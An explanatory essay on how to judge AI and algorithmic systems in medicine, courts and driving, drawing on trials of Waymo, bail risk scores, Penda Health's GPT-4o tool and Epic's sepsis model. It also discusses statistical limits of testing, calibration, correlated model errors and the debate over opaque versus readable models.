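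In an early comparison, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, counted 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles to October 2023, against a human benchmark of 2.80. Waymo's figures to March 2026 cover roughly 220 million miles in five areas, with most of those miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table uses Waymo's count of serious crashes and takes counts of the other two kinds from EVwire, a news site. EVwire puts the number of serious crashes avoided at 45 instead of 47. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

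| Kind of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 |
| Airbag opened | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

The benchmark is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would do better. That average is the right standard for judging whether Waymo's cars make a city's streets safer, but too low for judging whether they drive better than a careful professional. Waymo also decides where its cars go. It reports its own crashes, under an order from the American road safety regulator, and Hawkins, a transport journalist, notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo (2025) states in its release notes that its methods will change with new research,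 so percentages from different years may not be strictly comparable. Even so, the benchmark would have to be very far off for these problems to explain the difference between 50 serious crashes and three.

The top row of the table combines deaths with serious injuries, which are far more common. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 220 million miles would bring two or three deaths. A fleet of ordinary drivers could easily have none over that distance, or five, so Waymo's count of deaths is so far weak evidence either way. Proving that its cars have a lower death rate would take far more miles.

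Small numbers also make results from a single city hard to interpret. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that average drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta, and that its cars had none. If crashes happen independently at that rate, average drivers would also have none about 30% of the time (e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30), so the zero is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

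### Risk scores in court

The algorithm that outperformed New York's judges did so only in calculations on past bail cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested how seeing a risk score affects a judge's decisions.

The score was the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which awards points for a defendant's age and criminal history. It resembles Burgess's parole score from 1928 more than a neural network. It rates the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns those ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signature, with no money paid. The judge received the PSA in a random half of cases and decided without it in the other half. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of them in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

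Randomisation gave them a way around the selective labels problem. In an invented example, each group has 100 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 77 people on a signature, and 15 of them commit a crime. With the score, the judge releases 75, and 12 commit a crime. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released, so the judge with the score must have stopped three more of them. By the same reasoning, 63 people in the group with the score were released and behaved well, against 62 in the other, so one fewer person faced bail needlessly. The score has prevented four errors per 100 cases, even though the total number of errors in either group remains unknown.

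There was no such gain in the real data. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had. The score evidently changed some decisions, but the share of wrong ones stayed about the same. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect, with some hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

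Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that always following the PSA would have led the court to impose more unnecessary bail than the judge did, especially on defendants who were not white. Whether the judge or the PSA is better depends on how one weighs the errors. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongful release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any weighting between 0.01 and 100. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and it was also harsher than the judge.

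This may not contradict the New York study, because Kleinberg's algorithm had to release as many people as the judges did, and the PSA did not. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Much of the PSA's harshness may therefore come from the formula that turns risk ratings into recommendations, which a county could change without changing the ratings. The trial tested only one county's settings, and its data were interim, covering around 40% of the cases enrolled.

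A score can help only if judges know when to depart from it. *Algorithmic recommendations and human discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm. It found that most judges did worse in those cases than the algorithm would have done, while a small minority did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no clear sign that the PSA helped the Dane County judge to override it in the right cases. Still, the minority in the 2023 study shows that some judges know things the file leaves out and use them well. A ban on overrides would prevent other judges' mistakes, but it would also lose this minority's contribution.

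The small change in Dane County is consistent with *Man and Machine (2026)*, a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, which concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly decide as they did before, the scores can do little good or harm, whether or not they are accurate.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025, Penda gave half of its clinical officers, chosen at random, a tool called AI Consult. Each time an officer finishes part of a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning. The officer has to acknowledge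 a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The published figures imply that about 50% of visits had a treatment error with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

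In the first month with the tool, treatment errors fell too little to distinguish from chance, and officers left many red warnings unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, sent colleagues to coach the officers and showed each officer how often they left warnings unresolved compared with others. The share of visits that ended with a red warning dropped to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among officers who could not see the warnings. A hospital that installed the same model without these steps might see much less benefit.

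The study's measure of care is also a problem, because the reviewing doctors saw only the written record and the tool prompted officers to write fuller records. Some of the apparent improvement in care could be better note-taking. The doctors also did not agree closely about what counted as an error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. More than 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

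*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was a measure of patients' health, treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by a panel of experts. Penda's staff were again among the paper's authors, but OpenAI's were not. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* names the Gates Foundation as the funder.

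Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the patients were spread unevenly. One busy clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of those in the other. Comparing patients within the same clinic is therefore fairer, and the estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit was probably modest.

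As in the first study, the notes improved. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But the study found no evidence that officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs better, or that they found more cases of high blood pressure. The experts also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases.

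Notes may have improved while health did not because the tool mainly improves paperwork. Another possibility is that most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever get better whatever the officer does, so even a real improvement in care hardly shows. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, argues for the second explanation in the University of Birmingham's account, which adds that detecting a modest effect on serious outcomes might take more than 100,000 patients. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed in a child who may now need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A few such cases could justify a tool that costs four cents a patient, but a trial of this size would probably not detect them, or a few cases in which bad advice harmed a child.

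### Other places and later versions

All these results come from places that were ready for the system. The German sites chose to install Vara's software. Penda already had electronic records and years of experience with computerised prompts, and Waymo picks its own cities. A system may do worse where staff have less training or the equipment is older.

An AI system's performance on past cases may not carry over directly to new ones, even within one health service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. The system found 54% of the cancers, including many that surfaced only later, while the first human reader found 44%. The researchers then ran the system on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. They had to reset its thresholds because the new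 scans differed too much from the old ones. Such a trial run is much cheaper than a randomised trial and can catch this kind of problem before it affects patients.

Software also changes faster than trials finish. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying networks three times. MASAI's last participants had their mammograms in 2022, and its final results appeared in 2026. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-4o. A newer version will often be better, but nobody has shown that in a trial, and it may have different weaknesses. A hospital that relies on a published result for an older version is trusting the maker's judgement that the new one is at least as good.

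The human contribution is the hardest part of these results to carry over. MASAI measured radiologists working with software, and Penda measured clinical officers who were free to ignore it, so neither study measured how the software would do alone. Eisemann's team calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and the detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. But this calculation again uses past cases, and it assumes that radiologists who saw only the remaining, more suspicious scans would read them just as they did in the study and would keep their skill at recognising a normal one.

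## What testing can show about a neural network

Trials take years, and developers often replace a model before its trial ends, so anyone who buys or approves a model also depends on tests that take days or weeks and on checks during use. Before use, developers run the model on a test set, preferably one that includes cases from another place. During use, someone has to compare its outputs with what later happened. Both the tests and the checks cover a sample of the model's behaviour, and people have to judge how well that sample represents the rest.

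### Why written rules are easier to test

Suppose a benefits program pays a supplement to anyone who earns less than £300 a week. A tester who reads the code knows that the program treats all incomes below £300 alike, so she can cover most of what that rule can do by trying £299.99, £300 and a blank entry. Testers still miss faults in large programs, which combine thousands of rules, but they can use the code to decide where to look.

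A network has no such dividing lines to read. Its output depends on a very large number of weights acting together, and nobody knows in advance which images it will treat alike. A correct answer on one scan is therefore weaker evidence about the next scan than a correct payment at £250 is about a payment at £260.

Correct answers are also harder to obtain. Testers of a vote-counting program can invent as many ballots as they like, and Ireland's voting software was run on some 100,000 test elections. But every mammogram in a test set needs a biopsy or a year of follow-up to establish the correct answer.

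Repairs to a network are also harder to test. A programmer who corrects the income rule can retest just that rule and whatever depends on it. Engineers usually correct a network by training it further, which may change all its weights, so the new version can fail on cases that the old one got right. The engineers therefore need to repeat all the earlier tests, even those that seem unrelated to the repair.

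### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model makes no errors on n test cases, and let p be its true failure rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean record had less than a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is p ≈ 3/n. This approximation works well when n is above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they had not yet seen a particular disaster.

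If a model makes no errors in 1,000 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 0.3%. A model with that error rate would make about 3,000 errors in a million decisions, and a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first thousand. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 test cases without an error. A single error in 1,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.47%.

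For rare disasters, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven less than that, about 220 million miles, by March 2026.

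Even then, the record would show only that the cars were no worse than average drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations of safety would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. But using that evidence to predict deaths means assuming that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones.

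The calculation also assumes that both the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini notes this while defending the calculation as classical statistics, in an exchange among safety engineers that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly speaking, each software update restarts the count of miles. A company that carries its old miles over to a new version assumes that the new version is at least as safe.

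Test cases may also be less independent than they seem. If a network read 1,000 scans without error, but the scans came from only ten machines and the network's errors depended mainly on the machine, the hospital would have closer to ten independent trials than to 1,000. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26, so at 95% confidence the network could still fail on about a quarter of all machines. To lower that figure, the tester needs scans from other machines, because more scans from the same ten would hardly help.

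### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a model and the cases it handles in use. It is most harmful when the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the problem itself.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they learned. The images of COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, while the images without it came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering,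 therefore also separated patients with COVID-19 from the rest. Because training strengthens whatever reduces the error, the networks could learn to use these differences instead of signs of disease.

The networks did well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from the first two collections, even though the Spanish X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

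They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Researchers dispute how faithfully such maps describe a network, but the team also tested the letters' effect directly by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without COVID-19, the new letter multiplied the network's estimated odds of disease by about a million, enough to raise an estimate of 1% to above 99.9%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had far less effect.

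The networks could also learn real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to these signs. The researchers also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. The position of patients' shoulders, for example, differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. A network can also detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, which would help it wherever the disease was more common in one sex. A good result on outside data is therefore evidence that the model will work in similar places, but it does not prove that the model has learned to recognise the disease.

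This failure probably harmed few patients. DeGrave calls clinical use of these models "rare or nonexistent" in a 2021 account from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, partly because doctors had a laboratory test.

Later work found that careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. These detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only the shortcuts someone thought to look for. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* noted that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and that adding data does not necessarily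 solve it. If the extra images come from the same two sources, they may strengthen the shortcut.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals did use a model with a related flaw. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released it in 2018 to give early warning of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly. The model rated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. It used logistic regression rather than deep learning, converting a weighted sum like those Dawes studied into a probability.

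*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

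Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh thought this definition was of little use to patients, because clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, but he didn't think Epic had miscalculated. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, even though a doctor who has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis does not need an alarm.

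University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that tested the model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model did no better than a coin toss. Including later data would have made it look useful, because some of that data reflected doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses many small decision trees and is tuned to each hospital's past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table shows the threshold each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

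| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Patients flagged who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

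The model can also affect the data that researchers use to check it. The 2026 study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the study is more likely to count the patient as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. The researchers found no overall rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

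### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a network gives 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 900 will be right. If only 780 are right, the network is overconfident by 12 percentage points and has made 220 errors where its users expected 100. Chance alone would rarely move a well-calibrated network's accuracy more than two points from 90%.

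Calibration is different from accuracy. About 7% of stays at Michigan involved sepsis, so a model that gave every patient there a 7% chance of sepsis would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it could not have helped a doctor decide whom to examine. A model can also rank patients perfectly and still give them all probabilities that are far too high. The AUC does not reveal this error because it depends only on the ranking.

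Engineers can often correct overconfidence by checking past results and relabelling the scores, so that an output of 90% becomes 78%. But an average can hide large differences. Suppose a network made 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence. It got 720 of the 800 from familiar scanners right, but only 60 of the 200 from a new scanner. Relabelling every score as 78% would make the confidence too low for the familiar scanners, where 90% was accurate, and still leave it much too high for the new one, where only 30% of the diagnoses were right.

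The confidence a language model expresses in words has often been poor evidence of its accuracy. When Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, was released in January 2025, the leading models answered fewer than one in ten correctly but usually expressed high confidence. The test included only questions that leading models had got wrong, so the result exaggerates how overconfident those models would be on ordinary questions, and newer models may do better. Still, the result shows that stated confidence can be of little use on the hardest cases, where a user needs it most.

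Part of the problem may lie in how developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gets a better score by guessing. They propose telling the model that it will gain one point for a right answer, lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one and get nothing for declining to answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering raises the model's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. In a real decision, someone would have to choose t by judging how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

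### Handing over doubtful cases

If a network's errors are more common when its confidence is low, it can decide the high-confidence cases and pass the rest to a person. Suppose a network makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 400 of those errors are among the 2,000 cases with the lowest confidence. If people take over those 2,000, the network makes 100 errors in the remaining 8,000, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. People will also make errors on the cases they receive, which may be hard for them too. The arrangement is worthwhile if they outperform the network on those cases by enough to justify their time.

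Handing low-confidence cases to a person fails when the network is confidently wrong. If the 500 errors were spread evenly, 400 would remain among the 8,000 cases that no person sees, and the error rate in those cases would still be 5%. With the new scanner described above, a hospital that handed over every case below 85% confidence would hand over none of the 1,000, and 140 of the 200 diagnoses from that scanner would be wrong. The COVID-19 networks could fail in the same way, because a misleading letter in an image pushes the network's estimate towards certainty.

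Passing cases to a second model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of model at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper model's confident errors, and passing cases on to them brought only small gains. Errors were defined as disagreements with human raters, but the raters also disagreed with one another on some items, so the models may not have been wrong every time.

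A hospital can check for confident errors by having people also review a random sample of the cases that the network decides alone. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. The sample has to include enough cases from each scanner and each group of patients, or a problem confined to one of them will be hard to detect. The reviewers must also be able to recognise errors.

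### When many systems make the same mistake

Two readers who each miss 10% of cancers would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. Two copies of the same network would still miss 10%, because they give the same answers. Copying also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of running a seriously faulty system. If they use unrelated systems, on average one hospital will have a fault. If they all use the same system, there is a 1% chance that all 100 have the fault at once, and otherwise none do.

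Models bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting, which would affect people as well.

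The researchers also simulated hiring by firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure unfair rejection. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms did best with the latest models, because the models' greater accuracy made up for their more similar errors.

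Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much a panel of models is really worth. Each model judged which of two answers was better. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The researchers ran five openly available models with two kinds of instructions each, to make a panel of ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of items. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

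The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right, so this result doesn't mean that the weaker panel was better. On the same items, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, while that of the ten-judge panel was right only 60% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. Adding weaker models to a larger group of leading ones produced more independent information, but that mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. These findings are a reason not to treat unanimity as proof, since a user learns little more from three accurate models that agree than from one of them.

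People's errors are more varied in at least some respects. Goldberg's psychologists and New York's bail judges were less accurate because they were inconsistent, but inconsistency also means that a second person may catch what the first one missed. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did, though similar creative responses are not the same as shared errors in diagnosis.

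Human errors are not independent either, because people share training, habits and prejudices. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, people tended to find the same cases hard. So if two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers, a hospital cannot assume that both will miss the same cancer only 1% of the time. It has to measure how often their misses overlap, as it would for two networks.

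When every copy of a program has the same flaw, its maker can correct them all at once, whereas retraining thousands of officials takes much longer. But someone has to discover the flaw first, and that can be harder when everyone uses the same system. A radiologist who misses too many cancers stands out against her colleagues, but a hundred hospitals running the same faulty network may all have similar results, so comparing them would not reveal the flaw.

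## Whether a system can be trusted without understanding it

A hospital may know from tests how often a network is right but be unable to find out why it flagged a particular scan. Philosophers call this opacity. A deep network is opaque because too many weights interact for anyone to follow its steps. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts consult, is opaque because its makers keep the formula secret. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but a hospital with access to all of a network's weights would still not understand the network's decisions.

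### The case for readable models

The best-known argument against opaque models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points score like Burgess's. Her case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

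1. When a decision can do someone serious harm, people should be able to examine the reasons for it.
2. Nobody can examine the reasons for a deep network's output, and adding a separate explanation afterwards does not solve the problem.
3. For most such decisions, a readable model would be about as accurate.
4. People should therefore use the readable model.

Engineers often try to explain a network by fitting a simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin thinks this makes matters worse. If the imitation matched the network perfectly, a hospital could use it instead of the network. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the network in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

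A model that imitates another can also produce similar outputs from different facts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that handles them differently from COMPAS can make race look important. Saliency maps indicate which part of an image matters, but not how it affects the answer. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

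Rudin's evidence for the third premise comes mainly from data that fit in a table. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by examining the results, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records were produced. The team's most accurate models used only a few meaningful variables. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does, which fits the earlier finding about a formula with two variables.

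Long formulas also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the 130 or so items that COMPAS needs, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). If the formula needed only two items, about 2% would. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Courts tell judges to take this into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is missing from the score. With a readable model, they could see that it was missing.

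The third premise is weaker for images. Rudin argues that engineers can make vision networks partly readable without losing accuracy, and says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. But software that searched mammograms for features people had described was less successful than networks that learned their own features. Her argument therefore works well for courts and benefits offices, where the data are mostly short lists of facts. If a readable model would miss more cancers than a network, a hospital that chose it would need to show that having readable reasons justifies the extra missed cancers.

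### The case for a tested record

Medicine gives reason to doubt the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments with a convincing rationale have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent the disease from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because participants, who were at high risk of lung cancer, developed the disease and died more often when they took the supplements.

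Philosophers who defend opaque systems in medicine conclude from such cases that a tested record is better evidence than a plausible explanation when people understand causes poorly. If a record can justify prescribing lithium, it can also justify relying on a network, as long as the hospital uses the network only for the task it tested.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view by applying a theory called computational reliabilism to medical AI. Durán and another co-author, Formanek, had earlier set out the theory for computer simulations. Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate doses of chemotherapy. Its staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can establish reliability:

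- comparisons of the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result depends on some simplification in the model
- the history of successful and failed uses
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Under the theory's formal definition, the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those from an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. This is a low standard, because a system that is right 60% of the time would meet it when compared with one that is right half the time. Someone still has to decide how reliable a system must be for chemotherapy decisions, and test it on enough cases to make luck an unlikely explanation for its results.

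Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. A doctor who trusts a network because a second algorithm explains it also needs a reason to trust that second algorithm, which may be just as obscure to her. Rudin would agree, but the objection does not apply to a model simple enough to read directly. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often such a model would be accurate enough.

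Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief does not determine what to do. If a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and no record of accurate predictions can show which choice is right. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply by Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), discusses this gap between belief and action, and they find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear.

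### Which cases a record covers

A system's track record justifies relying on it only for cases like those in the record. Defenders of opaque systems accept this, and compare a network's permitted tasks to a drug's approved uses. However, it is hard to know which cases are alike without knowing what the network responds to. A radiologist would treat two chest X-rays as the same case if they differed only in the letter marking the patient's left or right side, but that letter could reverse the answer of the COVID-19 networks that learned shortcuts. Opacity therefore makes the record weaker evidence, because a hospital can't tell which differences between its patients and the test cases it can safely ignore. Software also often changes every few months, unlike a drug's composition.

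Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. But if a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

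Defenders of opaque systems rightly reply that the fault was in the proposed use of the network. It predicted deaths under the usual care, and nobody had tested it as a way of deciding who needed care. But a test on past patients would not have revealed the problem, because the predictions were accurate for them, and a trial might have revealed it only after patients had died. A doctor who saw asthma listed as protective would probably have objected immediately.

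Understanding a model thus gives further evidence about cases that nobody has tested, but only if someone examines the model. Epic's first sepsis alarm was simple enough to read, but hundreds of hospitals used it even though it counted a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Where no readable model is accurate enough, a hospital can partly make up for the missing evidence by testing a model it can't read more widely and allowing fewer uses of it.

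### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody asks this of people. A judge or official gives the main considerations in a few sentences, but cannot describe the brain processes that produced the decision. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, although that view may rest on impressions the judge could not put into words. Zerilli and colleagues would ask machines for the same everyday kind of reasons, and would set stricter requirements when the stakes are higher, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

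In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. The argument is valid, but critics have challenged both premises.

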